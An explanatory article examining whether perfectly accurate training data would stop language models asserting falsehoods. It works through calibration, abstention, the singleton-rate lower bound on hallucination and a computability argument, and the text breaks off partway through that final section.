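# Would perfectly accurate training data stop language models asserting falsehoods?

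## The question and the ways a model can come to say something false

A language model, such as those inside the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing. Much of what the models write is correct, but some of it is false, and the false sentences tend to read just like the true ones. Researchers call a plausible, confidently stated falsehood from a language model a hallucination, whatever its cause. One simple explanation is that people write false things and models learn to repeat them. If this were the only cause, a model trained only on true statements would not hallucinate.

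In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

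Cleaner data probably would not have prevented this. A web page with the wrong birthday could explain one of the three dates, and correcting that page might remove the error, but it is hard to believe there were three such pages. More probably, the training text mentioned the date rarely or never, in which case there was no false statement to correct.

### How a model learns and answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model reads a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then compares this prediction with the token that did follow, using a score called cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training adjusts the model's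 internal numbers, its parameters, to bring the average down. For whole texts x drawn from the training distribution, with p̂(x) the probability that the model gives to x, the quantity to minimise is

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)].

Nothing in the formula refers to truth. OpenAI's article on the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out that training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. It explains that spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows rules, whereas a pet's birthday follows no rule and can't be predicted from patterns. If a model has not learned a person's birthday, it minimizes its expected loss by giving each day of the year a probability of about 1/365, which results in a loss of 5.9.

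To produce an answer, software draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The software divides the model's raw scores by a setting called the sampling temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the learned probabilities, and near 0 the software picks the most likely token almost every time. If the model is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, a temperature of 1 yields a different date on each attempt, while a temperature near 0 yields the same date each time, almost certainly a wrong one. In both cases, the probabilities were spread in a way that accurately reflected the missing information, but the answer states a single date as fact.

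A model that has only had this kind of training on a large corpus is a base model. It continues any text in the style of its corpus and makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward responses that people or automatic graders prefer.

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the corresponding outcomes occur. For example, of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. One that gives 1/365 to every possible birthday is calibrated, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Base models are often well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became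 less so after reinforcement learning.

A model that lacks the answer can abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". Models with about the same knowledge can make very different numbers of false statements depending on how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. OpenAI says such guessing persists because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score.

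In late 2026, models still differ widely in how they respond when they don't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions, measures the share of these responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), even though only one model is more accurate on the same benchmark. The rate tracks a model's willingness to guess, which post-training can change without any corrections to the original corpus.

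### What "perfect data" can mean

People who speak of perfect training data may have any of three properties in mind. Error-free data contain only true statements. Complete data also include every fact that anyone may ask about. Data may, besides, show when to say "I don't know". A corpus of three sentences is enough to separate these properties:

*Anna was born on 4 March. Ben was born on 12 July. Carla is Ben's sister.*

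Suppose that all three sentences are true, so the corpus has no errors, but it does not contain Carla's birthday. A model trained on it has a pattern for answering a question about her birthday but no date to put in it. Adding "Carla was born on 30 November" makes the corpus complete for a user who asks only about these three people's birthdays, though it still contains no example of declining to answer. If the user then asks when Carla's first grandchild will be born, nobody can answer, but every birthday sentence in the corpus contains a date.

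No training corpus can give a general-purpose model every fact. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that facts about the world keep accumulating, while a corpus is a finite snapshot. The remaining option is to train on examples of abstention, but these are hard to write because they have to match what the particular model doesn't know, which depends on how its training went. The sentence "I don't know Carla's birthday" records what its writer didn't know. The model may have been trained on the date elsewhere in the corpus, and may or may not have retained it.

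Some developers build hedging into the training text anyway. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a synthetic training set that ties each fact to be memorised to a real Wikipedia passage. The reasoning written out in SYNTH includes explicit markers of uncertainty, so that a model can learn to give the right century instead of a precise but wrong date. SYNTH therefore aims at two of the three properties, truth and examples of doubt, so a good result from it would not by itself show that truth alone was enough.

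### Four routes to a false assertion

Ruth Ellery is an invented botanist who was born on 9 October 1931 and published her first paper in May 1950. A model can come to say something false about her in four ways.

| Route | What the training text contains | Question | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The falsehood was in the data | A web page that gives her birthday as 19 October | When is Ellery's birthday? | 19 October |
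| The fact was absent | Her papers, but no birthday | When is Ellery's birthday? | 2 June |
| The fact was present but not retained | One obituary with the correct date | When is Ellery's birthday? | 2 June |
| True material was combined or applied wrongly | Her date of birth and the date of the paper, many times over | How old was Ellery when her first paper appeared? | 19 (she was 18) |

The answer "19 October" is an imitative falsehood, meaning that the model repeats a false statement from its training text. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, formalizes this by dividing the training data into a correct part and an incorrect part. If an item of knowledge occurs only in the incorrect part, a model trained on the data cannot give the right answer. Real corpora rarely divide so cleanly. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, treats contradictory sources and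 outdated facts as separate causes. A model trained on text containing both 9 October and 19 October could produce either.

The other three answers are fabrications, meaning false statements that the model composed and that do not appear in the training text. Correcting the text does not help where the fact was missing, because there is no error to correct.

Failure to retain a fact is more complicated, because a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it. It counted the fact as known if the model also answered four separate questions about it correctly more often than not, two of them with the direction reversed. For example, a model may answer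 correctly that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

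These figures show that a model can give a false answer even when the true statement is in its training data, and even when the model has stored it. They do not measure how often models answer falsely in ordinary use, because a fact counts as unknown if the model fails even one of four questions. Nor do they show that models store nearly everything, because the facts come from an encyclopaedia that developers take care to include in their corpora. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. Across 16 open models, supplying only the first token of the correct answer corrected a large share of the errors. That token also rules out many wrong answers (the word "October" leaves 31 possible birthdays out of 365), so a fair count of stored facts has to subtract lucky guesses.

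A model can get Ellery's age wrong even when every fact it needs is true and available. Subtracting 1931 from 1950 gives 19, but she was still 18 in May because her birthday had not yet come. Kalai and colleagues give a real example. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the related reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. They attribute the failure mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, because it receives the word in chunks rather than single letters. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that hallucination involves failures to retrieve, compare or apply knowledge as well as missing knowledge.

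The routes are difficult to tell apart from a model's answers alone. The model's "2 June" looks the same whether the obituary was missing from the corpus or left no trace in the parameters. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording brings out the correct answer, the knowledge was accessible and the model misapplied it. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, the knowledge was probably absent or out of reach. The test is useful and easy to run, but it cannot isolate imitative falsehoods. A model that has firmly learned "19 October" will give that date under every wording, so the test puts it in the same category as a model that never read any date. Distinguishing the two requires examining the training data or running an experiment that changes them.

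Chatbots that search the web can also repeat falsehoods they find there. *New sources of inaccuracy?* recounts how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system took the falsehood from a flawed source in its search results, so no correction of the training corpus would have removed it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots gave misinformation when asked about false claims then circulating online, but those errors may also have come from search results rather than training data.

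### Two positions and the quantity that separates them

One position holds that whether models say false things depends mainly on the quality of their training text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) counts this quality among the fundamental determinants of how often models hallucinate and in what way. The argument has force because models copy errors, cannot check statements against the world during training, and learn a falsehood repeated on many websites much as they learn a well-attested fact. *It's All Training* adds that when one model writes training text for another without verification, the first model's hallucinations pass into the second. Elon Musk acted on this view when he announced a plan to have the chatbot Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and to retrain Grok on the result, as Ngo reported in *Elon Musk says he is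 using his AI tool Grok* (2025). However, advocates of better data often mean more complete data as well as more accurate data, and the taxonomy lists "incomplete" beside "flawed" and "noisy".

On the opposing view, accurate data would not be enough, because fabrication follows from the way models learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must err at some minimum rate on arbitrary facts even if its training data contain no errors. They accept that false training text does harm, and they expect higher error rates with realistic data. They do not think hallucination is inevitable, since a model can abstain.

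The two camps therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest, but they still dispute what share of falsehoods each cause accounts for. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes into data, training and the moment of answering, and stress that one hallucination can have several kinds of cause. Students divide along the same lines. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), half of the twenty comments that blamed training data pointed to gaps, while others pointed to errors that people keep repeating.

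The removable share is the proportion of a model's false assertions that would disappear if someone replaced every false statement in its training data with its true counterpart and changed nothing else. Suppose we train one model on the original data and another on the corrected data, using the same recipe, and ask both the same set of questions. If the first makes H false assertions and the second makes H′, the removable share is (H − H′)/H. For example, if H is 200 and H′ is 170, the removable share is 15%.

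The phrase "leave everything else alone" excludes adding documents about Ellery, which would make the data more complete, and teaching the model to abstain, which would change its behaviour in another way. Either might reduce false answers. Deleting the page with the wrong birthday also differs from correcting it, because deletion may leave the model with no date and so replace an imitative falsehood with a fabrication. The result also depends on whether outdated statements count as false. For example, a sentence naming a prime minister may have been true when its author wrote it.

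The share of falsehoods that accurate data would remove can also differ from the share that are imitative. A model may fail to retain a corrected date and invent another, so its answer is still false but no longer imitative. Correcting the data can also remove some fabrications. If the data wrongly give Ellery's year of birth as 1921, a model may use it to compute an age that no document contains, and correcting the year would remove that fabrication.

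The choice of questions matters as much. TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, will tend to yield a larger share than a list of obscure birthdays, so any percentage applies only to a particular model and set of questions. Nobody has a list of every false statement in a corpus of trillions of words, so researchers have had to study the share indirectly, using mathematics, small models whose training text they control, and searches of real corpora.

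## The proof that error-free training data still leaves errors

To study falsehoods that do not come from the data, Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, assumed that every statement in the training corpus was true and asked how often a good base model would still generate false ones. For facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays, they proved that the rate of false statements is at least close to the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

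Their proof covered models that generate text without being asked a question, and it didn't consider "I don't know" as a response. In 2025 Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extended the proof to cover both in the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

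The theorems concern models that do well at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of real text, including text the model has not seen. No proof can show that every model errs, because some do not. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites a random document from an error-free corpus, but both do the pretraining task badly.

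### Estimating what the training text left out

The proof first uses a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose that a training set consists of 20 true sentences about birthdays. Eight give Albert Einstein's, five give Marie Curie's, three give Alan Turing's, and four other people, including the botanist Ruth Ellery, have one sentence each. The probability that another sentence from the same source gives a birthday not found in the first 20 is called the missing mass. The Good-Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of sentences, which here gives 4/20, or 20%.

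Removing the sentences one at a time shows why. If one of the Einstein sentences is removed, the other 19 still contain his birthday, but if Ellery's sentence is removed, hers is lost. In 4 of the 20 removals, the removed sentence would be new to someone who had read only the rest. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) describes the estimate this way, as a form of leave-one-out cross-validation.

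Let P(x) be the probability that a random sentence states fact x. After n independent draws, x is missing with probability (1 − P(x))ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of P(x)(1 − P(x))ⁿ over all facts. The expected fraction of singletons is the same sum with n − 1 in place of n, because one draw must state x and the other n − 1 must not. The two sums differ by at most 1/n.

The estimate is rough with 20 sentences but improves quickly as the sample grows. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 for counting animal species and credited its central formula to Alan Turing. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests it on transcribed conversations. In the first 100,000 words, 2,748 words occurred only once, so the method predicts that about 2.7% of the following words will be new. Of the next 100,000 words, 2,510 were new, or 2.5%.

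The estimate divides the number of singletons by the number of sentences, not the number of facts. In the birthday sample, four of the seven people have only one sentence each, so singletons are 57% of the facts but 20% of the sentences. Kalai and colleagues blur this distinction when they illustrate their result. They write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, but their formula divides by the number of training examples.

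The distinction affects whether a bigger corpus would help. Kalai and Vempala suggest that singletons will remain common even in enormous corpora, partly because developers remove duplicate documents and partly because, in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of the distinct items appears only once however much data is collected. The Pennsylvania conversations come close to that pattern. Words that occurred once made up 46% of the distinct words in the first 100,000 words spoken and 41% in the first 300,000. But their share of all the words spoken fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, and the estimated missing mass fell with it. Facts are far more varied than vocabulary and may run out more slowly, but the singleton rate can still fall when the fraction of distinct items that appear once stays constant.

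### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala use "factoid" to mean an arbitrary piece of information that is either true or false. Their example is a sentence about what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch one Tuesday, where she ate it and why she chose it. People write sentences like this all the time, so a predictive phone keyboard should assign them a high probability. But if a program composes such a sentence by itself, the sentence is almost certainly false, because most combinations of person, food, place and day never happened. Predicting text well therefore conflicts with generating true statements, and pretraining optimizes for prediction.

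The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one factoid and that every factoid in the training text is true. It also assumes that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen factoid more likely to be true than another. Its notion of calibration applies to facts instead of words. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for any probability z, the factoids it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in real text.

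The argument is short. Suppose that a fifth of real text states facts that the training sample missed. A calibrated model must then give about a fifth of its probability to factoids outside the sample. It has no way of telling which of them are true, and because the false ones are so much more numerous, nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%, for n training documents,

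hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n.

The last two terms allow for lucky guesses and for sampling error. Both are tiny if there are many documents and far more ways to be wrong than right.

Kalai and Vempala also showed that nobody could prove a much higher general minimum. They described a model that memorises the training facts and usually repeats one of them. With probability equal to the singleton rate, it instead picks an unseen factoid at random. This model would be useless as a chatbot, but it is close to calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, so calibration alone does not force a model to exceed that rate.

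One version of the theorem, which makes weaker assumptions about probabilities, has an error term that grows with the corpus and eventually makes the bound uninformative. That left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, closed this gap by analyzing how often a model produces statements absent from its training data, whether or not the model is calibrated. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, almost all of them are false. If it concentrates its probability on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones and almost certainly picks false ones. A bigger corpus may reduce how often a model goes beyond its training text, but under these assumptions nearly everything the model adds is still false.

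### Recognising a true answer

The 2025 proof instead compares giving a true answer with recognising one. Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible responses to a question into a valid set and an error set. For the question "When is Ruth Ellery's birthday?", the valid set contains "9 October" and "I don't know", and the error set contains the other 364 dates. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model's response is in the error set, averaged over the questions people ask. They assume that every response in the training text is valid.

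The proof uses a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are questions with responses drawn from the training distribution, all of them valid. The other half are questions with responses picked at random from the error set. A language model can act as the classifier. A response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, and as an error otherwise. K is the number of wrong responses to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The proof doesn't require anyone to run the test or show the model labelled errors.

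Let err_iiv be the fraction of test items that this classifier gets wrong. For any base model and any training distribution that contains only valid responses,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − k/K − δ.

The number k is the largest number of valid responses to any question, which is 2 for birthdays. The ratio k/K is therefore small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap. It compares two probabilities: that a response written by the model is above the threshold, and that a response from the training distribution is. If A is the set of responses above the threshold, p the training distribution and p̂ the model,

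δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

Suppose that users ask about Einstein's and Ellery's birthdays equally often, and that real text always answers with a date. The model gives 14 March a probability of 1 for Einstein. It has learned nothing about Ellery's birthday, so it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date for Ellery, including the right one. Her correct birthday makes up a quarter of the test, so err_iiv is 0.25. Half of the model's responses and half of the real ones are above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.25 − 2/364, or 49.5%. The model's actual error rate is half of 364/365, or 49.9%.

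In a talk explaining the result, Vempala summarized it as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He immediately added that this cannot be literally true, because the model could always say "I don't know". The calibration gap accounts for that case.

### The proof, above and below the threshold

The proof divides all responses into those above the threshold and those at or below it, then compares the model's errors with the classifier's in each group.

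Above the threshold, the classifier is wrong about every false response. For a given question, false responses fill half of the test and are drawn from at least K possibilities, so each one makes up at most 1/(2K) of the test items. The model generates each false response above the threshold with a probability greater than 1/K, so its errors in this group are at least twice the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the classifier is mistaken whenever a response is valid. Call this group B, and let p(B) be its probability in the training distribution. All training responses are valid and they fill half of the test, so the classifier's mistakes here amount to p(B)/2. The model must give group B a total probability of at least p(B) − δ, because the calibration gap is the most by which the two can differ. Only a little of this can go to valid responses: each question has at most k of them, and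 in this group each has a probability of at most 1/K. The model's errors in group B therefore come to at least

p(B) − δ − k/K,

and p(B) is twice the classifier's mistakes. Adding the two groups together gives the theorem.

In the example, all the errors come from the second group. The model has to put half of its probability on Ellery's possible birthdays, and only one of the 365 dates is right. Both steps of the proof compare the probabilities of whole responses, so the proof doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time or on the design of its neural network.

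### Why training makes the calibration gap small

If δ is large, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on errors. Suppose the model always answers "2 June" for Ellery. All its responses are above the threshold, while only half of the real ones are, so δ is 0.5 and the lower bound drops below zero. The model is still wrong half the time. A model that always says "I don't know" about Ellery has the same gap but makes no errors. So in this setting, a large calibration gap is necessary for avoiding errors but not sufficient.

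Kalai and colleagues explain why ordinary pretraining should leave only a small calibration gap. They multiply the probability of every response above the threshold by a number s, then rescale so that the probabilities for each question again add up to 1. At s = 1, where the probabilities are unchanged, the cross-entropy loss changes with s at a rate of p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is the calibration gap. If the model puts 60% of its probability above the threshold but only 50% of real responses are there, making s slightly less than 1 lowers the loss. A training process that keeps lowering the loss will make this change. When no small change of this kind lowers the loss, the gap is zero.

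The argument requires a model flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which is a modest requirement for a large neural network, and training that comes close to a minimum of the loss. Unjustified confidence raises the loss considerably. For an unknown birthday, giving 90% to one date and dividing the rest among the others gives an average loss of 8.2, against 5.9 for an even spread, because the favoured date is nearly always wrong.

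A small gap is a weak requirement, because δ measures the gap at only one threshold, whereas the usual measures of calibration combine many. A developer who has the training data can also check the gap easily in a real model, by comparing the share of training samples above the threshold with the share of the model's own outputs above it.

### Facts without a pattern

Getting a number from the theorem requires knowing how often the classifier fails. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, where each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of the other answers. The training text consists of N question-and-response pairs. Some responses may be "I don't know", which do not count when looking for singletons.

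The training data contain no information about the answer to a question they never answer, so one can train the model first and draw the correct answer afterwards without changing any of the probabilities. Suppose the classifier accepts j of the 365 dates for an unseen birthday. It will reject the correct date with probability (365 − j)/365 and accept, on average, a fraction j/365 of the wrong dates. These two error rates add up to 1 whatever j is, and each counts for half of the test, so every classifier has an expected misclassification rate of exactly one half on facts absent from its training data.

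The factor of 2 in the main theorem cancels this half. That leaves a minimum error rate close to the missing mass, which the singleton rate, sr, estimates. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In the other direction, there is an efficient algorithm whose model has no calibration gap and, again with a probability of at least 99%, an error rate of

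err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N.

The constants 35 and 13 come from requiring the bound to hold with 99% probability. The 35 is 6 ln 300, or about 34.2, rounded up, and the 13 is 5√(ln 500), or about 12.5, rounded up. Both could be smaller if the bound were allowed a higher chance of failing.

The model behind the upper bound memorises every answer in the training text, including those that appear only once (singletons). For other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training distribution and otherwise guesses at random, so all its errors are on facts missing from that text. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong. The proof uses singletons to estimate how many other facts are missing, and a model could answer every question about singletons correctly and still have the minimum error rate.

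### Birthdays and capitals

Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates for each person and no calibration gap. The formula then gives the following limits.

| Training examples | Deduction for sampling error | Lower bound for any such model | Upper bound for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 percentage points | None | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

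At 10,000 examples the lower bound is −71%, which rules out nothing. The formula is conservative, so this does not mean that a model trained on so few examples would be accurate. The lower bound rises above zero at about 330,000 examples. At 100 million, the two limits are so close that the singleton rate is a good summary of both. The deduction for the number of wrong dates, 2/364, is only about half a percentage point in every row.

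The table holds the singleton rate at 20% to show the effect of sample size alone. In practice the rate would change as a developer added text. Only birthday questions with their answers count as examples, so a corpus of trillions of words may contain far fewer of them than its size suggests.

These figures set a lower bound on H′, the number of false answers that remain after the data is corrected, but they don't give H, the number before correction. Suppose a model trained on ordinary text gave false answers to 30% of birthday questions, and the lower bound after correction was 18%. Correcting the text could then remove at most 12 of those 30 percentage points, so the removable share would be at most 40%. The bound applies to base models, since post-training can teach a model to abstain.

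Capitals of countries give a very different result. They are as arbitrary as birthdays, since no rule leads from "France" to "Paris", but there are only about two hundred of them and a large corpus mentions each one many times. If none is a singleton, the lower bound is below zero, and with 100 million examples the memorising model would err on at most 0.13% of questions. Einstein's birthday is also arbitrary but often repeated. Errors therefore depend on how often the training text repeats a fact, not only on whether the fact is arbitrary.

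Kalai and Vempala expect most titles of books and articles to appear several times, in bibliographies, publication lists and indexes, so their theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Models have invented them anyway, and in one case lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting made-up court cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, because a model's parameters have to store much else besides titles. The singleton rate therefore cannot account for all the errors a model would make after training on true text.

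Other statements follow rules, and a model that has learned the rule can get them right without having seen them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the year in which *The Shining* appeared, which a model has to read somewhere, with the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which it can work out. If the model has not learned the rule, the main theorem still applies, and neither accurate nor complete data would help.

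Kalai and colleagues show this with the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should end in "his mind". In both cases, a trigram model must predict the ending from "out of" alone. If it outputs "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first sentence and q in the second. When the two sentences are equally common, the error rate is one half for every value of q, however many correct examples the training text contains.

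Scientific conjectures fall between birthdays and arithmetic, because a model's training data may make some unseen statements more plausible than others without settling whether they are true. For these, Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and some of the missing mass then consists of discoveries. If each conjecture a model favours has a 50% chance of being true, the model will make, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. In their experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on data with more singletons recovered more correct results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. More singletons can therefore predict more discoveries in subjects with some structure to learn, as well as more fabrication about birthdays.

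## What the proof assumes and when its bound disappears

The singleton bound applies to calibrated models answering questions whose answers follow no pattern. Many questions people ask chatbots have answers that do follow a pattern, and the post-training chatbots go through can change their calibration. How much of the bound remains depends on which assumption fails.

### Trading errors for miscalibration

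In the OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums like 3 + 8 with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem allows such a program but implies that it must have a large calibration gap.

A model can make fewer errors by becoming less calibrated. Suppose the training text omits the answers to a fifth of the birthday questions people ask, and real text always answers such questions with a date. A calibrated model guesses on that fifth and is almost always wrong, so its error rate is about 20%. If it says "I don't know" for half of that fifth, its error rate falls to about 10% and its calibration gap rises from 0 to 10 percentage points. If it says so for the whole fifth, the errors disappear and the gap is 20 points.

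Pretraining penalizes a model for answering "I don't know" where the real text gives an answer. On an unknown birthday, moving half of the probability from dates to "I don't know" raises the loss from 5.9 to 6.6, and moving 99% raises it to 10.5. Post-training can use other objectives, so a developer can reward abstention and accept a poorer match to real text. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

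### Why abstentions in the corpus do not remove the bound

Putting "I don't know" into the training text would not necessarily have the same effect, because the theorem on arbitrary facts already allows for it. In the theorem, the text answers each question correctly with some fixed probability and otherwise gives "I don't know", and a well-trained model learns to match those proportions. Suppose that text about obscure people's birthdays gives a date 70% of the time and "I don't know" the other 30%. If a calibrated model is asked about Ruth Ellery, whose birthday it never saw, it will name a date in 70% of its replies, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

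Abstentions can lower the bound. If the text almost never answers a certain kind of question, a model trained on it will almost never guess at the answer. But abstentions remove the bound only if they cover exactly the questions whose answers the training sample missed, and the people who write the text cannot know which questions those will be. A developer could search the finished corpus for unanswered questions and add an abstention for each, but the corpus would then no longer be a random sample of real text, so the theorem would not cover a model trained on it.

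### Facts that recur, and the puzzle of invented references

For facts that the corpus repeats, such as capitals, the bound is below zero, so it sets no minimum error rate. Kalai and Vempala also give a version for several types of fact at once, with a separate singleton rate and miscalibration measure for each type. A model can therefore have a high minimum error rate for one type and none for another. In their example, half of all posts about who ate what for lunch appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it wrote about.

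References to books and articles should be among the safe types, since perhaps only titles published within the last day or so would be singletons. The singleton rate therefore cannot explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity is the cause, but their theorem does not cover it.

The 2025 paper has a broader category, "poor models", that could include this case. It covers models of a type that cannot represent a concept well and models that could represent it but fit it badly. Let opt be the smallest fraction of Is-It-Valid test items that any model in a given family gets wrong. The main theorem then gives

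err ≥ 2 × opt − k/K − δ.

A network too small to hold every title would have a high opt for titles, even if the corpus repeated each one ten times. The general theorem can therefore account for invented references, but nobody can calculate their number by counting singletons.

The remedy depends on the cause. Kalai and Vempala say that limited capacity would justify letting a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built entirely from its own training text. But if the titles had been missing from the training text, they would be missing from that database too.

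### Facts that predict one another

The simplest version of the 2024 theorem assumes that, after training, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true. A weaker version allows an unseen factoid to be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and multiplies the deduction for lucky guesses by r. If there is one true factoid for every million false ones, the deduction is 0.03 percentage points when r = 1 and 30 points when r = 1,000, which is enough to cancel a singleton rate of 20%.

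A high r means that some unseen facts are predictable. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people with regular eating habits. If a model learns that someone eats the same sandwich every day, it can be right about lunches that no document mentions.

The 2025 version assumes that the answers to different questions are independent, which also fails for many real facts. If the corpus gives Ben's birthday and says that Carla is his twin, a model can work out her birthday even though no sentence states it. The singleton rate doesn't account for such inferences. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts overlap, and that models might hallucinate less when each document contains several facts, which would make their bound too high.

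The theorem also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it fails. They could also be lower, for example if people mostly ask for facts about celebrities, which the training text repeats.

### Every falsehood counts the same

The theorem treats a birthday that is one day off and one that is six months off as equal errors. It also counts a long answer as an error if any part of it is false. Suppose a model writes biographies containing 50 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. Its factual precision is 99%, but its error rate in the theorem's sense is about 40%, because that share of its biographies cont
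ains at least one falsehood.

Kalai and colleagues say it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination for such answers. They also note that there are more ways to express doubt than "I don't know". The answer that Ellery was born "in the autumn" is true and useful, but the theorem on arbitrary facts allows only a full date or an abstention. The bound therefore applies to how often a model gives a false answer, not to how much the falsehoods matter.

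### A truth chosen to defeat the model

A more sweeping claim comes from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as any program that takes a string of text and always finishes with an output. They assume that each input has exactly one correct output, given by a computable function f. The developer may train the model on any finite number of inputs paired with their correct outputs. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one input wrong.

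Their proof uses diagonalization. The models' outputs can be arranged in an endless table, with a row for every model at every stage of training and a column for every possible input. The proof then defines the correct output for input 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct output for input 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct output for each input also differs from the outputs of all earlier models in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof works for any set of models that a program can list, and Xu and colleagues say that this includes all current language models.

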